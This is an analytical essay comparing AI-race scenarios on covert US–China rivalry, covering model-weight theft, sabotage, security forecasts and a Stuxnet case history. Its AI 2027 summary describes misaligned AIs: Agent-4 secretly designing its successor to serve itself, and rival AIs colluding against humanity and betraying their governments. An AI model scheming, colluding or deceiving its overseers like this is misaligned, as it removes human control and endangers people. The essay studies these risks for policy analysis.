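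AI 2027 shares several of MAIM's assumptions, and by the summer of 2027 both governments understand the stakes. But fear of sabotage doesn't lead either of them to stop.

AI 2027 tracks the race with a progress multiplier, which measures how many times faster research on better algorithms goes with AI than without it. At a multiplier of 10, a company makes ten weeks of such progress in one week.

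### Years of spying, then a theft

Chinese intelligence has been inside OpenBrain for years before any major incident. It keeps up with the company's research methods and probably steals some code occasionally, because both are much easier to take than model weights and the theft is much less likely to be noticed.

In mid-2026 China is about six months behind and has about 12 per cent of the world's AI computing power. Its leaders begin merging the country's AI research into one national effort, with a huge data centre and secure housing for researchers at the Tianwan nuclear power plant. Some party members talk about blockading or invading Taiwan to cancel out the West's advantage in chips. The intelligence services prepare to steal OpenBrain's weights. They expect to succeed only once, since OpenBrain will notice and tighten its security. If they steal the current model, Agent-1, they may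 lose the chance to steal a better one, but if they wait, OpenBrain's security may become too strong to breach.

In AI 2027, Chinese intelligence waits to steal a more advanced model from OpenBrain. By January 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-2, which triples the pace of its algorithmic research. About 250 people know what Agent-2 can do, including 50 government officials and several spies. Many of the spies act under pressure, for instance because they have family in China.

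In February, with an insider's help, Chinese hackers copy Agent-2's weights in under two hours, relying on speed more than concealment. An AI that monitors network traffic detects the transfer, and the signs of a state operation are unmistakable. Russia also tries to steal the model but fails because it started too late. The Chinese theft is only espionage, but everyone knows China did it, so the American president knows whom to retaliate against.

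The quick discovery of the theft is less certain than the scenario suggests. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, reports that about ten workshop participants put the chance of the US government learning of such a theft within a month at 47 per cent. Dean raised this estimate because in the scenario Washington is paying close attention to AI by then. If the theft had gone unnoticed, China would have had Agent-2 and the president would have had no reason to retaliate.

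### Retaliation and plans for force

In AI 2027, the US president authorises cyberattacks to sabotage DeepCent. By then the Tianwan site holds 40 per cent of China's AI computing power, and its operators have isolated it from outside networks and divided it internally. The attacks do no serious immediate damage. Both countries then move military forces around Taiwan to show that they are serious. The escalation from espionage to military signalling takes about a month.

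The White House puts military and intelligence staff on OpenBrain's security team and concentrates on preventing another theft instead of immediately following the failed attacks with harsher ones. One spy remains at the company until August, when wiretaps expose the leak.

By then OpenBrain's multiplier is 25 and DeepCent's is 10. The White House asks the Pentagon to plan strikes on Chinese data centres as a last resort. It also considers using the Defense Production Act, which gives the government powers over private industry, to hand other American companies' data centres to OpenBrain. Diplomats outline an arms-control treaty, but officials would rather extend the American lead.

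China has fewer good options. Some officials suggest another attempt to steal the weights, perhaps by getting people into a data centre. Others want action against Taiwan, where one company, TSMC, makes more than 80 per cent of American AI chips. China has an obvious interest in a treaty, but its approaches to American diplomats fail.

In the autumn, OpenBrain's researchers find signs that its newest model, Agent-4, is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers didn't intend. Agent-4 also runs the company's cybersecurity, partly because the danger of Chinese infiltration is great, so a model that may itself be an adversary controls OpenBrain's defences.

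A committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide whether to stop using Agent-4. China is only two months behind, so a pause would give up the American lead unless Washington could also hold DeepCent back. Those who want to keep using Agent-4 argue that sabotage severe enough to do that would probably require physical strikes, which they consider as extreme and unlikely as a last-minute treaty.

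### Two endings without a war

In the first ending, the committee votes six to four to keep using Agent-4, which secretly designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests. Agent-5 offers, among other things, to carry out untraceable cyberattacks on China, and the committee gives it more freedom to act. By now China is three months behind and its leader is afraid of misaligned AI. He offers unprecedented concessions in return for a pause, but the president refuses because America is winning.

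In 2028 Agent-5 convinces the American military that China is building terrifying weapons, while China's AIs convince Beijing of the same about the United States. Both countries arm themselves heavily but don't fight. In 2029 they agree to end the build-up and replace both AIs with a new one, jointly designed to serve both countries. The two AIs have secretly struck a bargain at humanity's expense, and in 2030 the new AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

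In the second ending, the committee votes six to four to slow down. OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4, returns to safer models and loses its lead. To compensate, the president transfers the trailing American companies' computing power to OpenBrain, giving it half the world's total. By December 2027 OpenBrain and DeepCent are in what AI 2027 calls a "cyberwarfare deadlock", in which each side hacks the other with partial success. The American attacks and DeepCent's precautions against them slow DeepCent by about 25 per cent, while OpenBrain is slowed less.

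OpenBrain has five times China's computing power, and this now worries China much more than hackers do. China wants both sides to slow down and is considering war if they don't. It was already preparing to invade Taiwan. Diplomats discuss a pause, a joint project and an international inspectorate, but neither government wants to be seen giving in or trusts the proposed ways of verifying a deal, and they do nothing.

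By February 2028 the Americans have regained a small lead and are slowing China's progress by 40 per cent. China's Tianwan site is so well protected that the most promising targets are outside it, such as chip deliveries and the power supply. OpenBrain's AI offers the president a compromise with China. He chooses to keep racing, hoping that China won't fight, or that the two sides can make a deal before a war goes nuclear.

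In July 2028 the American and Chinese AIs negotiate a treaty. China's AI, which is misaligned, secretly betrays its government in exchange for a share of the resources in space. Both countries agree to replace their chips with new ones that can run only AIs that keep the treaty, and the danger of war recedes. In 2030 the AIs help protesters overthrow the Chinese government in a bloodless coup, and a world government forms under obvious American control.

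### The security forecast

Dean adapts a scale from the RAND Corporation that rates a project's security by the strongest attacker it can stop with 95 per cent probability. Level 1 stops amateurs with up to $1,000 to spend, and Level 2 stops professional hackers with about $10,000. Level 3 stops criminal syndicates and insiders with about $1 million, and Level 4 stops ordinary operations by foreign intelligence services, which cost up to $10 million. Level 5 stops a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states, which can last several years and cost up to $1 billion.

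Dean rates protection for weights and for research secrets separately. To earn a level for weights, a project must be able to stop the corresponding kind of attacker from stealing them in under two months. The weights fill several terabytes, so owners can make theft much harder by closing fast internet connections out of the data centre. Secrets are far smaller, and an employee might be able to reproduce them from memory. To earn a level for secrets, a project must keep the attacker from getting more than one kilobyte of the past month's ten most important kilobytes. Dean estimates that stealing secrets takes about a million times less bandwidth than stealing weights, but his own example of one kilobyte against two terabytes a month gives a ratio of about two billion.

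Many people also have access to a project's most important secrets. The forecast counts the staff with access to more than a tenth of the key information from the past 30 days, and those among them who are leaking it to the other side as spies or under coercion.

| | Dec 2024 | Dec 2025 | Dec 2026 | Apr 2027 | Aug 2027 | Dec 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain's security level for weights | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
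| DeepCent's security level for weights | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| OpenBrain staff with access to key secrets | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 | 300 | 200 | 100 |
| Of these, leaking to China | 5 | 10 | 20 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| DeepCent staff with access to key secrets | 200 | 1,000 | 400 | 300 | 200 | 100 |
| Of these, leaking to the United States | 0 | 10 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The American estimates start from a spy rate of half a per cent, which Dean considers roughly consistent with the number of spies among the thousand most important people in the Manhattan Project. The rate rises to 1 per cent in 2026. The number of spies then falls, mostly because OpenBrain gives fewer people access. It can do this because AI does most of the research by then. Automated research therefore makes espionage harder, though it also makes the secrets more valuable.

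Some of the forecast draws on two polls at AI security workshops. In the first, in November 2024, 21 of 27 respondents agreed that a state would probably steal frontier weights from an American company before 2030. Seventeen thought that no company would reach Level 5 security for its weights without strong legal pressure and government help. Fifteen disagreed that a government spending more than $100 billion could bring a whole frontier project to that level in under six months.

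About ten people answered the second poll, in January 2025. They gave a 51 per cent chance that a US government project with 200 top researchers would include at least one spy or coerced person, even if officials tried to keep such people out. The figure for a Chinese project was 32 per cent. They gave a 42 per cent chance that a data centre on the scale of Stargate, OpenAI's building programme, would reach Level 5 before 2028. Dean has the American project reach Level 5 for weights at the end of 2027, because AI and government involvement advance unusually quickly in the story. That is a reasonable way to build a scenario, but it means the December 2027 security levels follow more from the plot than from the poll.

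### How much sabotage slows each side

Dean estimates the percentage of a rival's progress multiplier that an attacker's sabotage prevents it from gaining between one date and the next. He compares this with hacking ability, measured by a "hacking horizon". An AI has a hacking horizon of ten hours if it can solve half of the hacking tasks that would take a top five-person team ten hours. In the table, the American lead is the American horizon divided by the Chinese one.

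| | Dec 2025 | Dec 2026 | Apr 2027 | Aug 2027 | Dec 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US project slows China's by | Under 1% | 2% | 3% | 10% | 40% |
| China's project slows the US one by | Under 1% | 1% | 2% | 3% | 5% |
| American hacking horizon | 50 minutes | 5 hours | 24 hours | 400 hours | 200,000 hours |
| Chinese hacking horizon | 12 minutes | 2 hours | 10 hours | 100 hours | 4,000 hours |
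| American lead | 4.2 times | 2.5 times | 2.4 times | 4 times | 50 times |

These figures are from the first ending, in which OpenBrain keeps racing. In the second ending, the slowdown in December 2027 is 25 per cent because OpenBrain has given up its lead.

The forecast explains how to read its percentages with an example that seems to use the wrong one. In the example, China slows OpenBrain to a multiplier of 25 in August 2027, when it would otherwise have reached 27.78. That is a 10 per cent slowdown, but the table gives 3 per cent for China's effect on the US project, which would mean OpenBrain would otherwise have reached about 25.8. The 10 per cent is the American effect on DeepCent, whose multiplier of 10 would otherwise have been about 11.

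By the same method, the 40 per cent slowdown in December 2027 leaves DeepCent with a multiplier of 200 instead of about 333, while OpenBrain has 1,000 instead of about 1,053. Sabotage therefore widens the gap between them from about three to one to five to one. This is a large advantage for the Americans, but it does not come close to stopping DeepCent, whose research is still twenty times faster than it was in August.

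In a poll at the second workshop, participants estimated that the United States would need a 23-fold hacking lead to gain at least an extra month on China within three months through sabotage. This amounts to slowing China by about a third. Dean reads the result as a range of roughly 10 to 50. The forecast for December 2027, a 40 per cent slowdown with a 50-fold lead, is in line with that.

The rest of the table has less support. The poll didn't cover leads as small as 2.4 or 4 times, so the 3 and 10 per cent slowdowns are Dean's own judgement. The hacking lead also doesn't fully explain the slowdowns. It is about 4 times in both December 2025 and August 2027, but the slowdown rises from under 1 per cent to 10 per cent. This is partly because neither side in the forecast makes sabotage a priority until 2026, and even then they make only minor attempts at data poisoning, which means slipping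 harmful examples into a rival's training data.

The lead of 50 times is uncertain. Through 2026 the hacking horizons come from Cybench, a set of 40 tasks from professional hacking contests, but OpenBrain's AI solves all of them by the end of that year. Dean assumes that hacking ability then grows with the progress multiplier, so the sharp rise in sabotage at the end of 2027 depends on the scenario's forecast of how quickly AI research will speed up. The poll question imagined a Chinese AI with a horizon of one day, but in December 2027 the Chinese AI in the scenario has a horizon of 4,000 hours, or about two years of full-time work for a five-person team.

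The attacks also become more open. At first both sides try to keep them covert, since a hidden flaw can disrupt a rival's project for weeks or months. Later they worry less about discovery because relations are already bad.

### If defence wins

Dean tentatively expects that, through 2028, both sides will be approaching a limit that favours defence. Attacks become more advanced, but so do the AIs that each side uses to find and repair weaknesses in its own systems. AI 2027 cites earlier theoretical work as predicting that better AI will eventually favour the defender. The forecast gives no figures for 2028.

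Covert rivalry might become a lasting state if each side kept trying to get into the other's AI project, but most attempts failed and the damage settled at a low level. Hostile acts would then stop escalating, which is the first condition for a lasting state. Neither government would have much reason to fear that a hidden attack was about to ruin its project.

But the scenario's deadlock isn't stable. In December 2027, neither side can do decisive damage through cyberattacks, yet China considers war because American computing power threatens to leave it permanently behind. Good defences protect China's project from hackers but can't give it more chips. A deadlock in cyberspace would last only if the weaker side believed it could live with the result of the race.

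Better defences might also change what saboteurs attack. Two months into the deadlock, American planners are considering power and chip supplies as targets because the data centre is so secure. Defenders' eventual advantage applies to computer networks, so it offers less protection against this kind of sabotage.

### How the forecast has held up

AI 2027 places its main events earlier than its forecasters now expect. When they published the scenario, they thought 2027 was the most likely year for AGI, but their median estimates were already somewhat later. In July 2025 they revised their model, making its median date for an AI that can replace a company's best programmers a year and a half later.

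*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that progress on quantitative measures was running at roughly 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. The AI Futures Project, which maintains the scenario, has also conceded that it overestimated how much AI was speeding up research in early 2025. It made that estimate before METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, published a study in which AI tools slowed down experienced programmers.

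The 65 per cent figure covers 2025 and doesn't measure espionage or sabotage, but it can give a rough idea of the delay. The theft comes 22 months after the scenario's publication. At 65 per cent of the pace, it would come after about 34 months, in early 2028, and the cyberwarfare deadlock would move from December 2027 to the spring of 2029. But China could steal a weaker model at any time, and the scenario's spies wait only because they want a better one.

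By December 2026, several parts of the covert rivalry are due on the original calendar:

- China has had spies inside the leading American company for years and regularly takes its research secrets.
- Beijing has begun to merge its AI research and build a secure central site.
- Chinese intelligence is preparing to steal model weights.
- Each side has made small attempts at sabotage, slowing the other by 1 or 2 per cent.

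The theft of Agent-2, the American retaliation, the military moves around Taiwan, the strike plans, the deadlock and the treaty are all still in the future. Outsiders could confirm a merger of Chinese laboratories fairly easily, but the rest of the list is much harder to check, since a 1 per cent slowdown would look like the ordinary delays of a large project.

The original story also gives one company, OpenBrain, a commanding lead in the United States. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (Veld, 2026), a later scenario from the same project, gives OpenBrain two rivals only a month behind it. That might help a foreign spy, who would have three companies to steal from, but make a saboteur's job harder, since disabling one company would barely slow the country as a whole.

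### A transitional stage with a risk of war

AI 2027 treats covert rivalry as a transitional stage because it predicts that a race to superintelligence will end in "war, a deal, or effective surrender". In both endings the two governments reach a deal, although in the second the United States later becomes dominant as well. The rivalry fails the first condition for a lasting state because attacks become more damaging and more open. It fails the third because the theft of Agent-2 sets off retaliation and hostility never returns to its earlier level. It meets the second because both sides keep preferring to stay below open conflict.

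The United States and China come close to war in the scenario. The Americans plan strikes on data centres, and China considers war over Taiwan and over AI. AI 2027 presents its race ending as the most plausible continuation and its slowdown ending as the most likely way for humans to stay in control. Neither ending includes a war, but that doesn't mean the authors think war is unlikely.

The peaceful outcome depends heavily on the AIs. In December 2027 human diplomats have several options for a deal but choose none, because neither government trusts the other to keep its word. Seven months later two superintelligent AIs solve this problem with a treaty that new chips will enforce. If the AIs couldn't do this, or if either government refused to let an AI negotiate, China would still be falling behind and considering war, and the scenario would be much closer to a slide into war.

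How long the rivalry lasts also depends on the speed of AI progress. In the slowdown ending, 17 months pass between the theft and the treaty. But AI 2027 says the leap from capable research assistants to AI that surpasses people at everything, which takes up 2027 in the story, could plausibly take up to five times as long. The same thefts and failed attacks would then be spread over several years, and for most of that time an observer could easily mistake the rivalry for a lasting condition.

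## How other scenarios classify covert rivalry

In both endings of AI 2027, covert rivalry gives way to a deal within a few years. Other writers have imagined it lasting longer, ending in an invasion or never mattering much. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, give it the most prominent place. Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and their research agenda sorts the world's possible responses to advanced AI into four regimes:

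- **Light-Touch:** companies lead and governments mostly leave them alone, much as in 2025.
- **US National Project:** Washington races to superintelligence and tries to control AI development everywhere.
- **Off Switch and Halt:** governments build the means to stop dangerous AI work worldwide and eventually use them. Barnett and Scher favour this one.
- **Threat of Sabotage:** great powers keep each other's AI below a dangerous level by threatening to interfere with it.

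They set no end date. They think AI could far surpass human experts in the 2020s or 2030s, and that a halt might last for decades.

### Sabotage as a regime of its own

The Threat of Sabotage scenario closely resembles MAIM and is supposed to work without cooperation. Barnett and Scher say it "may be a default", since states that found sabotage easy could use it whenever a rival alarmed them. It could develop from Light-Touch or a US National Project if the projects were poorly protected. Barnett and Scher are much less sure that it would be stable.

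Stability depends on timing. Barnett and Scher use the idea of breakout time, which here means the time a country would need to advance secretly beyond the level of AI its rivals will tolerate. The rivals have to notice the attempt and stop it before then. If noticing takes *d* months, stopping takes *s* months and breakout takes *b* months, the regime needs

d + s < b

Suppose, with invented numbers, that spies need five months to recognise a forbidden project and saboteurs need four more to disrupt it. A breakout time of twelve months leaves a margin of three. If automated AI research cuts breakout time to six months, the regime fails, even though the spies and saboteurs are as good as before. Inspectors who could spot the project in one month would restore it.

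The regime also needs projects to be secure enough that terrorists and criminals can't steal the models, but open enough that rival governments can monitor and damage them. Barnett and Scher don't say how an owner could do both, though they do ask what a palatable version of "putting bombs under each other's data centers" would look like.

Most of Barnett and Scher's remedies involve treaties. Countries could let each other monitor AI sites, as the Treaty on Open Skies allowed reconnaissance flights. They could lengthen breakout times by dismantling data centres and chip factories, as navies scrapped ships under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. They could also track all AI chips and ban data centres in bunkers or on submarines. The regime was supposed to need no cooperation, but it would need a good deal to last, and Barnett and Scher acknowledge that with these measures in place it would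 look much like an Off Switch.

They describe several ways it could fail. Frontier training is easy to detect while it takes many thousands of advanced chips, but dangerous training would become much harder to detect if a small amount of extra training on an existing model were enough to make it dangerous. Governments might not have sabotage methods ready in time. Each operation also uses up a method while the victim improves its defences, so the supply could eventually run out.

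Stronger defences might have calmed the rivalry in AI 2027. In Threat of Sabotage, successful attacks hold development back, so good defences would set off the race that the regime is meant to prevent.

Barnett and Scher also wonder whether leaders would be willing to order serious attacks. They observe that past sabotage has typically happened in wartime, but two of their three examples, the American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's, happened without open war. These cases show that governments will sabotage a much weaker opponent, but the regime requires the United States and China to be willing to sabotage each other.

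Even if deterrence between governments worked perfectly, states that no longer feared each other might still rush to build superintelligence for economic reasons and lose control of it.

Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high under Threat of Sabotage, the same as under a US National Project and higher than under Light-Touch. They rate the risk of losing control of AI as lower than under either of those scenarios. These ratings are their own judgements, and they openly want readers to prefer a halt, but the trade-off is plausible. A world in which governments regularly attack each other's most valuable projects would probably develop AI more slowly and have more crises.

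They come closest to treating covert rivalry as a lasting state, because nothing in the design of their regime ends the rivalry. They don't expect the regime to remain stable unaided, though, and hope states will use it as a route to an Off Switch.

### Aschenbrenner and the national project

*Situational Awareness*, an essay series that former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024, predates these regimes. It was an early statement of the concern that China would steal American AI secrets and that the race could end in war. Barnett and Scher based their US National Project partly on this series and partly on the writing of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

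In this scenario, the US government first helps American companies with security and tightens export controls, then takes a leading role in AI development. The project automates AI research and reaches superintelligence ahead of China. The government uses this advantage to shut down competing projects and perhaps to force other countries into an American-led order.

In this scenario, sabotage is an obstacle. The project has to keep its lead, protect its secrets, and avoid provoking its rivals into sabotage or escalation until it wins. If the plan works, covert rivalry is a transitional stage that ends in American dominance. War is one of the likelier ways it could fail, because the plan depends on China taking no decisive action as the American advantage grows. Barnett and Scher consider the strategy extremely dangerous and don't endorse it.

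### Ten endings from one think tank

*The future of AI* (July 2025), by four researchers at the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, presents five scenarios intended for testing policies. Each starts in mid-2025 and has two endings. The scenarios differ in how fast AI improves and in whether one dominant actor or several competitors develop the most advanced systems.

| Scenario | Ending | Ends in | Covert action by states | War between states |
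|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | A bright winter | 2029 | None described | No |
| Plateau | Decentralised mayhem | 2029 | Governments overlook hacking that hits their rivals | No |
| Big AI | The agent economy | 2028 | None described | No |
| Big AI | Silicon blackmail | 2028 | None described | No |
| Diplomacy | Licensed utopia | 2032 | A country tries to steal model weights | No |
| Diplomacy | Unstable pause | 2031 | Secret military AI work, but no theft or sabotage | No |
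| Arms race | Hot war | 2028 | Theft, then attacks on power supplies | Yes |
| Arms race | Multipolar world | 2029 | The same, then repeated cyberattacks | No, but a nuclear standoff |
| Take-off | The cognitive revolution | 2032 | None described | No |
| Take-off | Loss of control | 2032, with an epilogue to 2196 | None described | No |

Only "Arms race" makes covert rivalry central. American and Chinese leaders both believe that AI will decide who is militarily superior, and each country sets up a secret national project. Chinese intelligence plans to steal model weights but waits for better models, as it does in AI 2027. In early 2027 it steals several recent models from FrontierAI, the leading American company, with the help of an insider who has worked there for two years.

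American officials discover the theft quickly and keep quiet. Carson found similar tacit cooperation in the Korean War, but here the silence hides preparations to retaliate. Within a month Washington extends its export controls to European suppliers of chip-making equipment, which infuriates the European Union. In February 2028 an American cyberattack cuts off much of the power to China's main AI site and delays the Chinese project by a month. China disrupts power grids near American data centres, but backup generators limit the damage.

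China's president then offers a pause in military AI and links it to China's actions over Taiwan. The United States refuses because nobody could verify the pause. A month later, Chinese troops land on Taiwan in one ending, and Chinese ships blockade it in the other.

Both endings follow the same theft and the same exchange of blackouts, so sabotage alone doesn't explain the war. It contributes, because China comes off worse in the exchange and its president grows more desperate, but he worries more that superhuman AI will give the United States a permanent military lead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly argues that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to lead to war. It also describes the effects of superintelligence on international relations as very hard to predict.

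In Hot war, automated command systems retaliate within seconds. When the fighting turns against China, its president orders strikes on American data centres, and the United States hits Chinese ones in return. Washington warns that it will treat another attack on its AI infrastructure as a nuclear first strike, and the scenario ends there. Attacks on data centres come late in this war, which begins over Taiwan, whereas MAIM's escalation ladder places them before wider hostilities.

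Multipolar world is the CFG scenario closest to a lasting state. A nuclear standoff over the blockade ends in a truce, and outside auditors monitor data centres and chip factories. From time to time one side accuses the other of cheating, hackers attack AI infrastructure, and someone threatens missile strikes. Each crisis recedes because neither government will escalate on intelligence it can't verify. On the three conditions for a lasting state, the rivalry survives shocks, both sides prefer to stay below open conflict, and the attacks show no clear upward trend.

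The truce in CFG's scenario is supposed to lead to something more durable, but it has lasted little more than a year when the story ends. The auditors gain authority with every crisis, and people hope that tamper-proof chips will make verification reliable if the peace holds for two more years.

Governments in the other scenarios have less reason to attack. In Plateau and Big AI, they conclude that AI won't be militarily decisive, or at least isn't yet. In Take-off, a Chinese company stays close to the frontier and both countries release powerful models for anyone to download, which probably leaves less worth stealing. AIs carry out the most elaborate covert attack in Take-off, assassinating dozens of political and corporate leaders while a terrorist group claims responsibility.

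Licensed utopia shows that an agreement can lead to espionage, which it treats as a single shock that the parties' relationship withstands. The United States, the EU, China and dozens of other countries sign a treaty that licenses advanced AI. In 2032 a country outside the treaty tries to steal a licensed company's model. The cyberattack fails, but investigators learn that two researchers had been blackmailed into revealing important methods. The members tighten security and suspend new licences, and the treaty survives.

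### Two exercises for governments

*AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota, 2026) reports on a workshop that the Centre for International Governance Innovation and Canada's Privy Council Office held in Ottawa in March 2025. About 30 people took part, including intelligence officials and AI researchers. The scenarios look ahead to 2030 and differ in how fast AI progresses, how well people can control it, and how many developers are at the frontier.

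The relevant scenario is Hypercompetition, in which two or more actors have superintelligence that they can control. The economy grows exponentially, and the main danger is "hyperwar", in which AI systems fight faster than people can direct them. In Hyperpower, a single actor controls superintelligence, and the danger is global tyranny.

The report suggests that governments consider protocols for "scaled and predictable sabotage and retaliation", among other measures to limit the risk of hyperwar, and cites MAIM in support. A state would then know roughly what response a given act would bring, which could prevent panic. But, as with MAIM's warnings, the saboteur would have to give up most of the advantages of secrecy. The protocols would also be hard to negotiate, since each government would have to admit that it planned to attack the other's projects.

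The Canadian exercise therefore treats sabotage as a tool for governments to regulate, and war as a possible result if they don't. It is closest to the slide to war, though the danger comes from AI competition as a whole, and covert attacks are only one part of that.

*AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) was published by the British Government Office for Science, and the government uses such scenarios to test its policies. Its five futures combine six uncertainties: AI capability, distribution and access, security, adoption, labour displacement and global cooperation. The last is whether AI competition and militarisation will worsen conflict. The report does not treat sabotage as a separate uncertainty.

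Cooperation is relatively strong in Augmented Growth, where international standards keep most AI systems secure, and weak in Take-Off, where developers neglect safety as they race each other. The study projects that global competition will generally continue, with spheres of influence forming around the United States and China. Rivalry is part of the background and persists to 2030, but the study doesn't classify it as a stable condition or as a step towards war.

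### What horizon and plot do to the classification

| Set | Horizon | What varies | Role of sabotage | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Situational Awareness* (2024), as Barnett and Scher develop it | The decade ahead | Whether the American project succeeds | Obstacle to the leader | Transitional stage ending in American dominance, with a high risk of war |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which proposes MAIM | Some years, not decades | Outcomes of an American project | Deterrent | Transitional stage ending in verified agreements |
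| AI 2027 (2025) | To 2030 | Whether the leading company slows down | Stage after a theft | Transitional stage ending in a deal, with war close |
| Barnett and Scher (2025) | Open | How governments respond to advanced AI | A regime of its own | Lasting state in form, with a high risk of war; they hope for a transition to an Off Switch |
| CFG (2025) | 2028 to 2032 | Speed and concentration of development | Central in one scenario, minor or absent in four | Slide to war in one ending, a short truce in another; mostly unclassified |
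| Cass-Beggs and da Mota (2026) | To 2030 | Progress, control and number of leading developers | Tool to regulate | Risk of a slide to war |
| Government Office for Science (2026) | To 2030 | Six uncertainties | Not a separate variable | Background rivalry; no reading |

Only one scenario in the table comes close to describing a lasting state, and it gives no dates. In AI 2027's slowdown ending, 17 months pass between the theft of the weights and the treaty, and in CFG's Arms race, about a year and a half passes between the theft and the landing or blockade. A story that stops a year or two after the first serious attack is too short to show a lasting rivalry, even if the rivalry hasn't ended by then.

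A scenario that covers only a few years can also obscure the long-term risk of war. Suppose covert rivalry carries a constant 5 per cent chance of war each year. The chance of avoiding war is about 81 per cent over four years (0.95⁴), so most four-year scenarios would end peacefully, but it falls to about 21 per cent over thirty years. Two writers could therefore agree about the annual risk and still seem to disagree about where covert rivalry leads.

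Plot has the opposite effect, because writers who want to show the consequences of a choice need a decisive event, and years of failed hacking don't provide one. CFG splits each scenario into "two distinctly different paths", and its Arms race scenario splits at the moment of greatest tension. The outcome of AI 2027 also depends on a single committee vote.

The number of peaceful endings is weak evidence of how likely peace is. CFG chose its scenarios partly because they were diverse and thought-provoking, so the one war among its ten endings does not mean that war has a 10 per cent chance. For the earlier edition of the British scenarios, experts voted for the five that were most diverse and informative.

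Covert rivalry in these scenarios depends more on the speed of AI progress than on how much time the scenario covers. In the scenarios where it is intense, superintelligence is close, so the side that is behind has a deadline. In CFG's slower scenarios, governments lose interest in an arms race because AI no longer looks militarily decisive. None of CFG's scenarios combines slow progress with a lasting belief that AI will decide who dominates. Under those conditions, governments would have a reason to keep spying and sabotaging, but no deadline to force a war or a deal. Covert rivalry is probably most likely to last in that setting.

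Barnett and Scher's regime is compatible with that world because it has no timetable. But it also has no events, so it can't show how two governments would react if an operation killed someone or a hidden project was discovered.

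## The historical precedent: Stuxnet and the covert campaign against Iran

The sabotage in these scenarios is invented, but Iran's nuclear programme suffered actual sabotage for about two decades. The United States and Israel attacked it with malware, and Israel, by most accounts, also killed scientists and blew up equipment. In June 2025 both countries bombed the programme openly, and in February 2026 they went to war with Iran again. Both sides of the argument over MAIM cite the malware called Stuxnet, but the events that followed it are better evidence of where covert rivalry leads.

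### How Stuxnet worked

Iran enriched uranium at Natanz in gas centrifuges, tubes that spin uranium gas so fast that the lighter atoms, which sustain a chain reaction, separate from the heavier ones. The same centrifuges can make fuel for power stations or material for bombs (Congressional Research Service, *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production*, 2026). Officials close to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, put the failure rate of Iran's standard model, the IR-1, at up to 10 per cent a year, so a saboteur who broke a few more could expect the engineers to blame the machines.

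The control systems at Natanz had no internet connection, so someone had to bring the malware inside. The journalist Kim Zetter, in *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2026), reports that a Dutch mole installed it on machines in Iran in autumn 2007. This early version closed valves in six of the 18 cascades, or linked groups of 164 centrifuges, that made up one section of the plant, and took over the monitoring system so that operators would not notice. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5* (2013), the attack could have damaged many centrifuges without destroying enough to make anyone suspicious.

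A later version, which probably reached Iran in 2009, attacked the motors. In *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) suggest that the attackers infected personal computers in Iran and that staff unknowingly carried the malware into the plant on a removable drive.

Once inside, Stuxnet searched for a particular Siemens controller connected to enough of two makes of frequency converter, the devices that set the speed of electric motors. For 15 minutes it drove the motors from their normal 1,064 hertz towards 1,410, close to the speed at which the aluminium rotor of an IR-1 centrifuge flies apart. After about 27 days of normal running, it slowed them drastically for 50 minutes, then repeated the cycle after another 27 days. It switched off the alarms during each attack. According to a New York Times report cited in security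 expert Bruce Schneier's *More Stuxnet News*, it also recorded normal readings and played them back to the operators.

On this timetable, Stuxnet interfered with the motors for 65 minutes in every 54 days. An engineer who checked the equipment at almost any other time would have found it working properly.

The malware stayed hidden for about three years, until it spread beyond Natanz and made other computers crash. In June 2010 a small Belarusian antivirus company found it while investigating a customer's faulty machines in Iran, and larger firms then analyzed it. Albright and colleagues think the spread was unintended but hard to avoid, because the malware had to infect many computers to have a good chance of reaching the right removable drive. In November President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad acknowledged that hostile software had caused problems for a "limited number" of centrifuges. Researchers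 and journalists widely attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel, but neither government has officially acknowledged a role.

### How much damage it did

In late 2009 or early 2010, Iran removed and replaced about 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz, according to Albright and colleagues, who worked from the IAEA's quarterly reports. That was more than a tenth of the 8,692 installed at the peak. Zetter (2011) put the number at 1,000 to 2,000 over a few months. The plant would normally replace about 800 in a year, or 200 in three months, so even the low estimate is five times the usual number.

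The evidence that Stuxnet broke centrifuges at Natanz is good but circumstantial. The speeds written into the code match the IR-1 closely, and the timing fits Iranian officials' own statements about when the malware arrived. But Albright and colleagues couldn't confirm that Natanz used either of the two makes of converter the code targets. Bad parts could also have caused the failures, although that would not explain why centrifuges that Iran had begun installing by early 2008 did not break in such numbers until late 2009. The plant's safety systems may have limited the damage by emptying the gas out of failing machines. The attackers did not destroy every centrifuge, but Albright and colleagues concluded that they may have succeeded for a while if they meant only to break some without being caught.

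It is much harder to say how much time this gained. *Stuxnet*, an article in Inquiries Journal, repeats a claim by US officials that the worm set the programme back by 18 months to two years. The inspectors' figures are hard to reconcile with a delay that long, because output of low-enriched uranium rose while centrifuges were failing and stayed higher afterwards. The plant did use more gas for each kilogram it produced, which might mean it was running less efficiently. Iran also briefly halted enrichment in November 2010 without explaining why, possibly to clean its computers.

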